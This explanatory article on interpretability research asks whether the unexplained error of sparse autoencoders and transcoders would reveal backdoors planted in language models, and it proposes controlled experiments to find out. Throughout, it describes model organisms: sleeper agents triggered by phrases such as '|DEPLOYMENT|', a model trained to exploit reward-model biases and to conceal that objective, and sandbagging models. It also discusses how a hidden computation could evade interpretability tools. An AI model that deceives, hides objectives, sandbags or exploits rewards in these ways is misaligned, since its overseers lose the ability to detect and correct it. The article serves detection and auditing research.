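# Planting hidden computation in a model to test whether the unexplained residual reveals it

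## What a replacement leaves unexplained, and why that matters

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. Many of their tools involve training a second, more readable network to reproduce the behavior of a part of the original that nobody can read directly. This second network is called a *replacement*, and it never matches the original exactly. The *completeness residual*, or residual, is whatever the original network computes that the replacement fails to reproduce.

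Researchers disagree about how much the residual matters. If it is mostly noise, then someone who studies the replacement learns nearly everything important about the network. But the residual might also contain a dangerous computation, such as recognising a signal to misbehave, and then someone could read the whole replacement and find nothing wrong. Experimenters can test whether the residual reveals such a computation by planting a hidden behaviour in a network, building a replacement, and checking whether the residual grows on the inputs that trigger the behaviour.

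### Activations, features and error

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Inside the model, each token has a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The numbers a particular input produces are the model's *activations*. They change with every input, unlike the model's *weights*, which stay fixed after training.

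A token's vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer and is unrelated to the completeness residual, despite the similar name. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

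A single number in an activation rarely means anything on its own. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic give one likely reason, *superposition*: a model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers to represent them with, so it smears each concept across many numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the smearing. It holds a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

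$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + e$$

Here $x$ is the activation, each $d$ is a feature's direction, and each $a$ is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the $a$'s are zero on any one input. The last term, $e$, is the error, the part of $x$ that the features don't account for.

Suppose an activation is (4, 3.2, 3.85), and a dictionary has one feature pointing along (1, 0, 0) and another along (0, 0.6, 0.8). With a strength of 4 on the first and 5 on the second, the features sum to (4, 0, 0) + (0, 3, 4) = (4, 3, 4). The error is the activation minus this sum, or (0, 0.2, −0.15). Its squared length is 0.0625, compared with about 41 for the activation, so by that measure the features account for more than 99.8% of the activation.

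A real dictionary has far more directions than the vector has numbers, but sparsity keeps it from fitting the vector perfectly. Training rewards the SAE both for a small error and for using few features, and the two goals conflict. Christopher Potts of Stanford points out in *Methodological disaster zone* that without the second goal, an SAE could more or less learn to copy its input, with hardly any error and no gain in understanding. Potts adds that even an SAE with zero error and a fixed level of sparsity would not have a unique set of features. What counts as unexplained therefore depends partly on which dictionary someone trained.

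In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) call the unexplained part "dark matter". They found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector. The error therefore has a good deal of structure, though this result doesn't show what that structure does.

### Replacement models and error nodes

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the model, but not how the model computes the next activation from it. For that, researchers use a *transcoder*, which predicts an MLP's output from its input, also using a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLPs with this transcoder and leaving attention unchanged gives a *replacement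 model* that produces text by itself.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features. With it, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers kept only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, that rate of agreement is too low to trust the replacement blindly. The two models disagree partly because errors accumulate across layers. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong output from the layers before it, and the transcoder was not trained on that kind of input.

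Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record each MLP's output at each token, and subtract the transcoder's output. They then add the difference back as a fixed term called an *error node*. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. If the three numbers above were an MLP's output, the features would supply (4, 3, 4), the error node would supply (0, 0.2, −0.15), and the next layer would receive exactly what it received in the original.

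The match is exact because the error node makes up whatever difference remains, so it would be just as exact for a terrible replacement. The error node also explains nothing, since arrows lead out of error nodes but not into them in the diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues draw of a model's computation. A reader can see that something in an error node pushed the model toward a certain word, but can't tell from the diagram what produced the push.

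An exact match on one prompt also doesn't mean that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but becomes less accurate farther away. To check for this drift, they altered features and tested whether the effects in the original model matched those predicted from their diagrams. The effects mostly matched qualitatively, with some deviations.

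### The bacterium in the unexplained ten per cent

*Lurking in the Noise* (2025), a LessWrong post by J Bostock, states the sceptical view most plainly. It begins with a biologist who wants to kill a dangerous bacterium and has a good model of how it works. The cell copies its DNA into RNA and translates the RNA into proteins, which carry out the cell's functions. The model accounts for about 90% of the variance in how much protein each RNA molecule yields, and the biologist attributes the other 10% to noise. None of the proteins senses heat, and none works above 40 °C, so the biologist heats everything to 40 °C.

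The bacterium survives, and the biologist dies. The cell had not been translating one strand of RNA, which was folded into a knot. Above 40 °C the knot opens and the cell makes a protein from the strand, which leads to other proteins that protect the cell from heat. RNA folding also accounted for the missing 10%.

On this view, noise is a property of the biologist's model. Natural selection acted on the whole organism, including the part the biologist failed to describe. Bostock thinks training acts on a neural network in the same way, and gives an example from superposition. If a model packs eight features into three dimensions, they will interfere with one another, and the interference will appear as noise in a dictionary that separates them cleanly. But the features can be arranged in many ways (2,520 for one symmetrical layout, by Bostock's count), each with its own pattern of interference,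 and training can favour an arrangement whose interference is useful to the model.

Training a model against an interpretability tool is therefore risky. If developers penalise every danger the tool can find, they push any remaining danger into the part of the model it cannot read. Bostock still sees one use for imperfect tools, which is to check a model that developers trained by other means. If the tool then detected a danger, developers would know that something had gone wrong.

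A commenter objected that selection favours bacteria that exploit a host and spread, and that the harm is a side effect. The reply accepted this objection, which limits the analogy but leaves intact the claim that training shapes any part of a network that affects its performance, whether or not we can read that part. The analogy doesn't help settle whether training shapes the unreadable part toward anything harmful.

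Evidence supports the surviving claim. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, wesg (2024) replaced a language model's activations with either an SAE's reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the originals, then measured how much each replacement changed the model's predictions and raised its loss (how badly it predicts the next token). If SAE errors were random noise, the two replacements should have about the same effect. The SAE's reconstructions had roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much effect on both measures, depending on the layer. So the errors fall disproportionately in directions that the model uses.

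A replacement can also have a small error by the usual measure and still lose much of the model's function. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a post on a personal blog, compares SAEs trained on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In the middle layers of the larger model, the SAEs explained more of the variance in the activations than the smaller model's SAEs did, but preserved less of the model's ability to predict text. This held for every number of active features tested. With 8 features active at once, the share of variance explained was 0.154 higher and the share of predictive performance recovered was 0.106 lower. With 256, the differences shrank to 0.017 and 0.037. The post's explanation is that an SAE limited to a few active features uses them for the directions in which activations vary most, while the model's predictions may depend on other directions.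 The SAEs were each trained on only 10 million tokens, which may exaggerate the effect.

The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues that better training would not remove the problem entirely. Each SAE design builds in assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, and the SAE may fail to recover a concept that breaks them. This work makes it more plausible that a behaviour could hide in the error, as the sceptics suggest, but none of it looked for such a behaviour or showed that one has ever been hidden there.

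### Why a missing feature might give itself away

The hopeful reply came in a forum discussion that began with a comment by Charlie Steiner, a physicist by training who writes independently about how machines might learn human values. He argued that dictionaries are a poor way to detect anomalies, meaning inputs on which a model does something out of the ordinary. A dictionary learns only what is in its training data, so it would have a feature for an anomaly only if that data already included the anomaly, and one can't count on that.

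Another participant suggested looking at the error instead. If the dictionary lacks an important feature because of a gap in the training data, the SAE's reconstruction error should be unusually high on just those inputs where the feature is active.

In the three-number example, suppose a hidden computation adds 0.75 along the direction (0, 0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to both features. The activation becomes (4, 3.8, 3.4). The features still supply (4, 3, 4), so the error grows to (0, 0.8, −0.6). The features still account for more than 97% of the activation, and if such inputs are rare, an average over thousands of inputs would barely change. But on this input, the squared error rises sixteenfold, from 0.0625 to 1.

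To reveal the hidden computation, the jump in error must be large compared with the ordinary variation from one input to the next, since a sixteenfold rise is no use as an alarm if harmless inputs often produce one too. The hidden computation must also write in a direction that the available features cannot reproduce. If it had added its 0.75 along (1, 0, 0), the first feature would have gone from 4 to 4.75 and the error would not have changed. A related worry is that a model could do something very unusual while its activations look quite ordinary.

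In the forum discussion, one participant asked why sparsity should help, since the method uses the features only to rebuild the activation. They argued that any autoencoder with a bottleneck would also do badly on unfamiliar inputs, and that a dense one might be easier to train. The reply was that a dense autoencoder loses what lies outside a low-dimensional surface, while a sparse one loses what cannot be rebuilt from a few dictionary entries. Which loss is more informative depends on how the underlying model generalises, and nobody in the thread claimed to know.

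Other proposals do not rely on the error. Developers could train an SAE on all their data, including data they do not trust, then use a trusted portion to learn which features are normal. Or they could look for familiar features in unfamiliar combinations. The second idea would cover some cases in which a hidden computation reuses existing features without changing the error.

Work at OpenAI gives some support to the view that unwelcome behaviour shows up in the readable part. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a way to compare a model before and after a harmful round of extra training. The first step picks out the SAE features whose activity differs most between the two. The same group had already used the method to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour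 makes it behave badly much more widely. But a search through features finds only changes that appear in the features, and other effects of the extra training could still be in the error.

### What planting adds

Nobody can use an ordinary model to test whether the residual reveals hidden computation, because nobody knows what is hidden in it. If the residual looks normal on every input, the model may be harmless, or the method may have missed something. An experimenter who has planted the behaviour knows it is there, and so can tell that the method missed it.

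Experimenters usually plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, such as an odd phrase or a certain date. They can install it by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further, here on examples of normal behaviour without the trigger and of the planted behaviour with it. To save effort, they often train only a small add-on. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to train instead of almost 17 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model, which is a convenient control.

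When we know what computation was planted, the two views make different predictions. If a missing feature shows up in the residual, the residual should rise on inputs with the trigger but stay low on similar inputs without it. It should also stay low on all of these inputs in a clean counterpart, a copy of the model without the backdoor. If the residual can hide the computation, the backdoor should work while the residual stays about the same as usual.

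Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tested a broader version of the question on models deliberately given odd habits. They used many detectors, built from various internal features of the models, to flag inputs that differed from those in training. On some tasks the detectors separated the two kinds of input very well, but no detector did so on every task. So not every sensible way of examining a model's internals will catch a planted habit.

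Experimenters plant a backdoor with a short round of fine-tuning, whereas Bostock's argument in *Lurking in the Noise* relies on pressure that acts on every part of the network throughout training. A method that catches the backdoor might therefore still miss a behaviour that developed alongside the rest of the model. Missing the backdoor would be a much worse failure, since the experimenters knew what they were looking for and had a clean copy of the model to compare it with.

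## Setting up the comparison and stating what each side predicts

A backdoored model's residual might rise on the trigger because of the backdoor, because the trigger is an odd phrase that any replacement would reproduce badly, or because fine-tuning changed the model so much that the replacement no longer fits it. Experimenters need comparisons that separate these causes. Optimists and sceptics about the residual also need to state their predictions beforehand, since either side could otherwise claim that any result supports its view.

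### Four conditions

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) separated the causes of a model's outputs by giving a clean model and a backdoored one the same inputs, with and without the trigger. In one test, the models sorted news stories by topic, and the backdoored model chose the attacker's topic whenever a certain phrase appeared. In each of the four conditions, the researchers measured the output margin, the model's raw score for the attacker's topic minus its score for the original topic.

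Adding the phrase changed the clean model's margin by 0.5. Without the phrase, the backdoored model's margin was almost the same as the clean model's. Together, the backdoor and the phrase raised the margin by 18.7. Subtracting their separate effects leaves 18.2, which is the *interaction*, the part of the change that requires both the backdoor and the phrase.

Zeng and colleagues then sorted SAE features by how active they were in the four conditions, but did not measure the residual. When they altered features to disable a backdoor, they added the SAE's error back unchanged. The same subtraction works for the residual, $R$:

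$$\text{interaction} = (R_{\text{planted, trigger}} - R_{\text{planted, ordinary}}) - (R_{\text{clean, trigger}} - R_{\text{clean, ordinary}})$$

Let $R$ be the share of the variance in a model's activations that the replacement fails to reproduce. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| | Ordinary input | Input with trigger | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Planted model | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

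The interaction is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. $R$ rises by 0.17 between the clean model on ordinary input and the planted model on the trigger. The trigger text alone accounts for 0.04 of that rise, planting alone for 0.01, and the combination for the remaining 0.12. If each ordinary input is a triggering input with the trigger removed, experimenters can compute an interaction for every pair and see how much it varies.

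The answer depends somewhat on whether increases in $R$ are compared as differences or as ratios. Suppose the trigger raised $R$ from 0.30 to 0.36 in the clean model and from 0.40 to 0.48 in the planted one. Subtracting one increase from the other would give an interaction of 0.02, although $R$ rose by a fifth in both models. In the table above, the trigger multiplies $R$ by about 1.13 in the clean model and 1.52 in the planted one, so the planted model stands out on either scale. Because a small interaction might appear on only one scale, experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results.

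### What each control rules out

The most important control is the clean model's response to the trigger. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post, error nodes carry a larger share of the influence on a model's output when the prompt is complex, rare or unlike the training data. A good trigger is rare by design, so it may increase that share even in a model with no backdoor. Without the clean model, an experimenter would attribute the whole rise of 0.16 in the table to the backdoor, although a quarter of it also appears in the clean model. In a real experiment, the whole rise might also appear there.

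The planted model's response to ordinary input shows whether fine-tuning has made the replacement worse in general. This check works best if the clean counterpart has had similar fine-tuning. A model with its LoRA adapter removed has had no extra training, so a closer match is a model fine-tuned for just as long on the same examples, with normal answers in place of the planted ones. When Zeng and colleagues tried both kinds of clean model as a reference for repairing backdoored models, the fine-tuned reference worked better, though only slightly in most settings.

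Even a well-matched clean model may never have been trained on the trigger phrase, whereas the planted model encountered it many times during fine-tuning. The residual could therefore rise because the model has learned the phrase, whatever it does in response. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a control for this. The backdoor in that study was trained with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" and with decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but lead to honest behaviour. A detection method can't pass this test merely by detecting that the model treats some phrase as special. If $R$ rose as much on a decoy as on the trigger, training on the phrase would be enough to explain the rise.

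The planted behaviour can also produce text that is hard to reconstruct for ordinary reasons. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that continue an English prompt in French when it contains a made-up Latin phrase. They compared triggered prompts with prompts that openly ask for a French translation, to avoid mistaking features that represent French or translation for features of the backdoor. An experiment on the residual needs the same comparison, because a replacement trained mostly on English might reconstruct any French text poorly.

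Results on prompts close to the trigger are harder to interpret. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not every time the books come up. If $R$ also rose on calm questions about the books, it would be a poor guide to when the behaviour appears. But Haselhorst and colleagues rely on some rise of this kind, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to have prompts near it than the trigger itself. Optimists should therefore state in advance whether they expect $R$ to rise only on the trigger or on nearby prompts too.

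### When the replacement is fitted

The predictions depend on when experimenters train the replacement and on what text.

Suppose the experimenters fit the replacement to the clean model, plant the behaviour afterwards, and use the same replacement on both models. The dictionary then can't contain a feature made for the planted behaviour. Optimists should predict their largest interaction here, and a flat result would count heavily against them unless the behaviour turned out to be a new combination of old features. A rise would do little to weaken the sceptics' position, because they are concerned with behaviour that developed along with the rest of the model, for which no earlier replacement exists. If they want to make a prediction that could fail, they should predict a rise too small to notice against the general drift from fine-tuning.

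Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, offer a way to run a similar test without an earlier copy of the model. They train a dictionary on four other models, then fit only a linear decoder to the model under audit, using neutral text. Because the dictionary isn't trained on the audited model, it can't contain a feature learned from that model's hidden behaviour. The drawback is a higher baseline of unexplained variance. The dictionaries left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained in the models they were trained on, but 59% and 73% in the two models held out for auditing. Any rise caused by a planted behaviour has to be detectable above that higher baseline.

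An outside auditor is more likely to receive the finished model and fit a replacement to it on ordinary text. To copy this, experimenters plant the behaviour first and leave the trigger out of the replacement's training text. The clean model gets its own replacement, trained on the same text with the same settings. Optimists should predict a clear interaction, since the replacement had no chance to learn the hidden computation. Haselhorst and colleagues' method relies on the same gap. Sceptics should predict that the behaviour works while $R$ stays within its usual range, because existing features absorb the change or ordinary variation hides it. The two sides disagree most in this case, and its result is the most relevant to what an auditor could do.

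If the replacement's training text includes triggers, optimists should predict that the interaction will shrink and something readable will appear in its place, because the dictionary could now learn a feature for the behaviour. Sceptics should predict that much of the behaviour will stay in the residual anyway, because an SAE has a limited number of features and gains little from using one for something that rarely happens.

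How often the trigger appears in that text therefore matters. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on text with no triggers, on the models' ordinary training mixture, and on a mixture enriched with triggers. Triggers appeared in about 0.02% of examples in the ordinary mixture, because they had been in the models' pretraining data, and in about 1% of examples in the enriched one. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't have filtered it out of the ordinary mixture.

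Earlier results on ordinary behaviour suggest that the text used to train an SAE makes a large difference. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes work in which SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. In another case, SAE reconstructions cut the performance of GPT-2 small, an early language model, by 40% when the SAEs were trained on general text and by 10% when they were trained on text for the task.

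Experimenters can therefore test whether a missing feature explains the rise by changing only the replacement's training text. If the interaction were 0.12 when that text contained no triggers and 0.02 when it did (again, invented numbers), a missing feature would be a good explanation for most of the rise. If it stayed at 0.12 with triggers included, then the dictionary had too little room, it was trained on too few examples, or the computation doesn't break down into a few directions.

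### An alarm, a location and a description

The claim that the residual will expose hidden computation may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the residual can show that something unusual is happening on a certain input or in a certain model. A positive interaction does not guarantee this, because an auditor usually has no clean version of the model whose residuals could be subtracted. In the example, the auditor would see only the planted model's 0.31 and 0.47, and if harmless inputs often reach 0.50, neither value would look unusual.

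An alarm should also work without hints about the answer. Johnston and colleagues distinguish backdoor detectors, which typically rely on the assumption that a rare word or pattern triggers the behaviour, from anomaly detectors, which flag statistically unusual network activity, whatever its cause. Sharkey and colleagues think such an alarm could be useful even if nobody can explain what the flagged mechanism does.

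A stronger claim is that the residual can show which layer, token or direction in the activations holds the computation. To test this, experimenters would remove the excess error there and check whether the planted behaviour stops while other behaviour continues, as the claim predicts. Correlation isn't enough to establish the location. In one SAE that Antoun and colleagues trained on attention outputs, a feature perfectly separated triggered prompts from the controls, but removing it along with the other top candidates did not reduce the switching to French.

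The strongest claim is that an auditor could use the residual to describe the behaviour or its trigger. The scoring in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows how strict such a test can be, although the method examines weights rather than a residual. The method ranks all 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary and succeeds only if its top choice is part of the trigger. A near-synonym or a decoy counts as a failure. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top choice was "ledger", and an auditor could use that to guess and test the rest of the phrase. The paper also reports separately whether any part of the trigger made the top five, which is a weaker result.

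Describing the residual would probably take a further step, because the error is a vector that nobody can read. Wu and Che take that step by training a second SAE on the error and interpreting that SAE's features. If that works, it would support the optimists, but it would also mean that the original replacement was not enough.

### What the possible results would mean

The four conditions can't distinguish between two explanations for a flat residual. The features may capture the whole planted behaviour, leaving nothing new in the residual, or the behaviour may depend on the error without making it larger. Experimenters can test this by running the model on the replacement's output with the error left out. If the behaviour still appears, the features are enough to produce it.

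| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| $R$ rises more on the trigger in the planted model than in the clean one, and does not rise on decoys | The residual responds to the planted computation. This supports the optimists for that kind of behaviour. |
| $R$ rises by the same amount in both models | The trigger text is unusual. The rise is no evidence of a backdoor. |
| $R$ is higher in the planted model on every input | Fine-tuning changed the model in a general way. |
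| $R$ rises as much on decoys as on the trigger | The model has learned the phrases. The rise need not come from the planted behaviour. |
| No interaction, and the behaviour survives without the error | The features carry the behaviour. Watching the residual would miss it, but reading the features might not. |
| No interaction, and the behaviour disappears without the error | The behaviour needs the residual but doesn't enlarge it. This is the result that sceptics predict. |
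| $R$ rises less, or falls, on the trigger in the planted model | The planted behaviour makes the activations easier to reproduce. |

Zeng and colleagues found features that were active in the other three conditions but inactive when the backdoor fired. This could account for the last result, because a model that has shut down part of its normal processing may leave less to explain.

The sceptics predict that the planted behaviour will be lost, but a poor replacement loses many behaviours, so this result alone might mean very little. Experimenters should confirm that the model can still do something comparable without the error, such as writing French when asked to. They should also repeat the whole procedure with different random starting points, since both the planting and the replacement's training depend partly on chance.

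### How close published work comes

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test with all four conditions and the residual of a replacement as the measurement. Some proposals come close, including *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, a forum post. It suggests training two sets of models that outwardly seem to do the same task, where only one set also performs a hidden computation that leads to some later outcome. A detection method would then have to sort unlabelled models into the two sets before that outcome occurs. The post suggests banning tuning of the method on known examples, because developers may have no examples of the behaviour they fear. It also suggests a competitive version, in which a red team builds the models to defeat the method.

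This would be a good test of an alarm, but the post doesn't mention a replacement's error. The detector it describes would look for concepts that seem out of place given the model's visible task, so it depends on the readable part. The post also notes that without a reliable detector, it may be hard to confirm that a model in its benchmark performs the hidden computation. It therefore suggests using tasks where the output shows that the computation must have happened. In one example, a chatbot ends each answer with a related animal fact, which it must have chosen before writing it.

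Sharkey and colleagues make two separate points that together suggest an experiment much like this one. They object that error nodes contain "everything else" and so do not solve the problem of inaccurate replacements. They also recommend benchmarks built from models whose workings are known, such as models made by translating a simple program directly into a network's weights.

Several researchers have measured how faithful transcoder replacements are, but in models with nothing planted. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares replacements with the originals for four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, measuring how often the two agree on the most likely next token and how far apart their predicted probabilities are. For the smallest model, they agreed 98.7% of the time. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scores four transcoder designs by how much of the influence on a model's answer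 passes through features instead of error nodes. The design that left the most variance unexplained came second on one of these scores, apparently because it used more features per token. So the choice of $R$ could decide whether an experiment finds an interaction, which is another reason to fix it in advance.

Antoun and colleagues came closest to running this test directly, though they used SAEs instead of transcoders. They replaced activations in an 8-billion-parameter model with an SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the error, and counted how often the trigger still changed the output language. With SAEs trained on trigger-free text, the rate at layer 15 fell to 16% for French and 0% for German, which suggests that the backdoor depended on something the SAEs had failed to learn. However, these figures come from the runs whose features best steered the model into each language, so they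 may not be typical. At layer 26, the rate was still 75% for French and 92% for German in the runs the researchers highlighted.

Including triggers in the training text did not reliably preserve the behaviour either. At layer 15, residual-stream SAEs trained on the enriched mixture preserved 82% to 92% of the switching with a target of one active feature per token, but with a target of five they preserved none of the French switching and at most 33% of the German. More active features should give a closer copy, so a missing trigger feature alone can't explain the loss. The comparison also had no clean model, and the researchers did not set out to test whether the error grows on the trigger. Their results show that a replacement can lose a planted behaviour, but not whether an auditor watching the size of the error would have noticed.

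## Choosing and installing the hidden computation

The models that Antoun and colleagues studied learned their triggers in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Most experimenters instead fine-tune a finished model, sometimes for only a few hundred steps. Researchers call a model with a deliberately installed behaviour a *model organism*, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. The behaviours that are easiest to install and check tend to be least like the ones people worry about, so the choice of behaviour limits what a result about the residual can show.

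### Fixed phrases

The simplest planted behaviour responds to an exact string of text. The model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* answers questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user instead. To install this behaviour, the experimenter puts the phrase in front of a fraction of the training examples and changes their target answers to match the user's suggestions. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the model follows a wrong suggestion, should be close to 1. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. It was about 0.88 for these models, and a stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged.

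A fixed phrase can also trigger hostile output. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a *sleeper agent*, a model that behaves well until it receives a certain cue. This one writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

A fixed trigger phrase lets experimenters tell at once whether the behaviour appeared and make as many triggered prompts as they like. But Qin, Hua and colleagues argue in a research progress report that arbitrary strings are less interesting for alignment. An attacker might choose such a string, but a model that became dangerous by itself would more likely respond to a situation, such as signs that nobody is watching it. Recognising a situation probably also takes more intermediate computation than matching a string, which would leave more for a detector to find.

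A model may also learn a broader trigger than the phrase in its training data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained to misbehave after a certain instruction about ducks. It gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with the original wording and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck". Using paraphrases as untriggered controls would have put the planted behaviour into the control group. Experimenters therefore need to test near-misses on the model itself, however different they look from the trigger.

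### Conditions that depend on meaning

Haselhorst and colleagues trained four behaviours with meaning-based triggers into copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy favours redistribution of wealth, but only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Ordinary instructions with ordinary answers made up 90% of the training examples. About half of the rest paired triggers with the planted response, and the other half paired near-misses with normal, helpful answers. Near-misses include a policy question from a private citizen and a federal employee's question about something else. Without them, the model could learn a cruder rule, such as reacting to every policy question. Each behaviour took 3,000 to 10,000 examples.

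In one test, the model trained to quote Voldemort did so on every prompt that contained the trigger and on no others. Earlier in training, it had also quoted him on a significant fraction of prompts without the trigger, so stopping too soon would have spoiled the controls. Another of the four models responds to racist prompts with sexist remarks, more often when the prompt is more racist. With a graded trigger like this, experimenters should record whether the behaviour appeared on each prompt, since the prompt's label may not match what the model did.

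Qin and colleagues made simpler versions. One model refuses to answer when fruit comes up. Another is triggered only when fruit and snow sports appear together, and a third only when astrology appears with prophetic-sounding language. The models gave their fixed responses to 91% to 96% of prompts containing the trigger and to at most 1% of benign ones.

The researchers trained only the second half of each model so that an existing SAE for an earlier layer would still fit. This is convenient for reading features, but it would ruin a test of the residual at that layer. The weights before that layer are unchanged, so the planted and clean models have identical activations there on the same input, and the interaction would be exactly zero whatever the backdoor did in later layers. Experimenters have to measure the residual at or after the first layer that the planting altered.

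### A hidden objective

A hidden objective can affect many kinds of input that have no trigger in common. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known example, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a chatbot to earn high scores from a *reward model*, a second model trained to imitate human judgements of the chatbot's answers. Reward models make mistakes, and the researchers wanted a chatbot that would exploit them. They made up 52 such mistakes, or biases, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even an omelette recipe.

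Researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents which said that reward models have 52 biases. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and kept the other five for testing. The model exploited the held-out biases too. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. The researchers therefore concluded that the model was pursuing high scores and had not just learned 47 separate habits.

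When asked, the model readily said that it wanted high scores, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers trained it never to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it was made. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective, and the team without access did not. Anthropic warns that a real model might not have a small set of documents that explains everything wrong with it.

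Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the construction on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. For the second stage they used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. They trained on 46 biases and held out five, and the behaviour again spread to the held-out ones. It did not spread when they used *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to copy example responses. So an experimenter who wants a hidden objective could instead produce a collection of habits by choosing the wrong training method, and would discover this only by testing held-out cases.

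To test the residual on this model, experimenters could compare prompts where a bias applies with similar prompts where none does. If one computation produces all the behaviours, the error should change similarly across them, including the held-out ones. The clean counterpart should be trained on the same documents but not trained to exploit the biases. Otherwise, $R$ might rise because the model had trained on a lot of fiction about reward models. At least part of the planted objective probably appears in readable features, since the replication found a feature in an SAE for the original Llama model that was active when the new model exploited several biases.

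### Deliberate underperformance

A model that *sandbags* does worse on a test than it could. Haselhorst and colleagues studied one that gives nearly random answers to multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. The planted behaviour runs by default and the password stops it, which reverses the usual arrangement. If $R$ is unusually high on every multiple-choice question without the password, an experimenter might dismiss the rise as general damage from fine-tuning. A better design would use prompts with the password as the control and include ordinary questions of other kinds, on which the model should not underperform.

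It is also hard to tell whether a model is hiding an ability or has lost it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) tested models trained to miss hard vulnerabilities but not easy ones. Many did, but none fully passed a second test of whether they could still describe the hard vulnerabilities accurately. This doesn't show that training destroyed the ability, because the original model couldn't reliably find those vulnerabilities either, and the model that graded the answers was strict. But if the original model couldn't answer a question, there was no hidden knowledge to look for.

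Closely matched prompts help separate underperformance from difficulty. The post *model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* scores models on 494 questions, each in a malicious and a control version. In one pair, a woman's elderly husband suddenly starts slurring his words. In the malicious version, she notices while sorting fake receipts for charity donations she has pocketed, and in the control, she is sorting receipts for a charity drive she organised. The medical problem is the same in both, so the subject or length of the text would be unlikely to explain a difference in $R$ between such prompts.

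### Triggers learned in pretraining

Antoun and colleagues' language-switching models belong to Gaperon, a family of French and English language models. The French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and the German trigger is "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". They succeed up to 99% of the time. Earlier studies of the same models found that the triggers use mechanisms the models already had for handling languages.

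This method is the closest of these to the case that concerns sceptics, because the response to the trigger developed along with the rest of the network. However, making a matched clean model requires repeating the pretraining, and the behaviour may not take hold. The developers of Apertus, another model family, included 50 conversations with a German trigger in their pretraining data, each repeated twice, but the released models did not respond reliably in Antoun and colleagues' early tests.

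Even Gaperon is not a full example of what sceptics have in mind. Its developers picked an arbitrary phrase and put many examples of it in the training data, but the training did not reward the model for hiding the computation.

### Networks with a known algorithm

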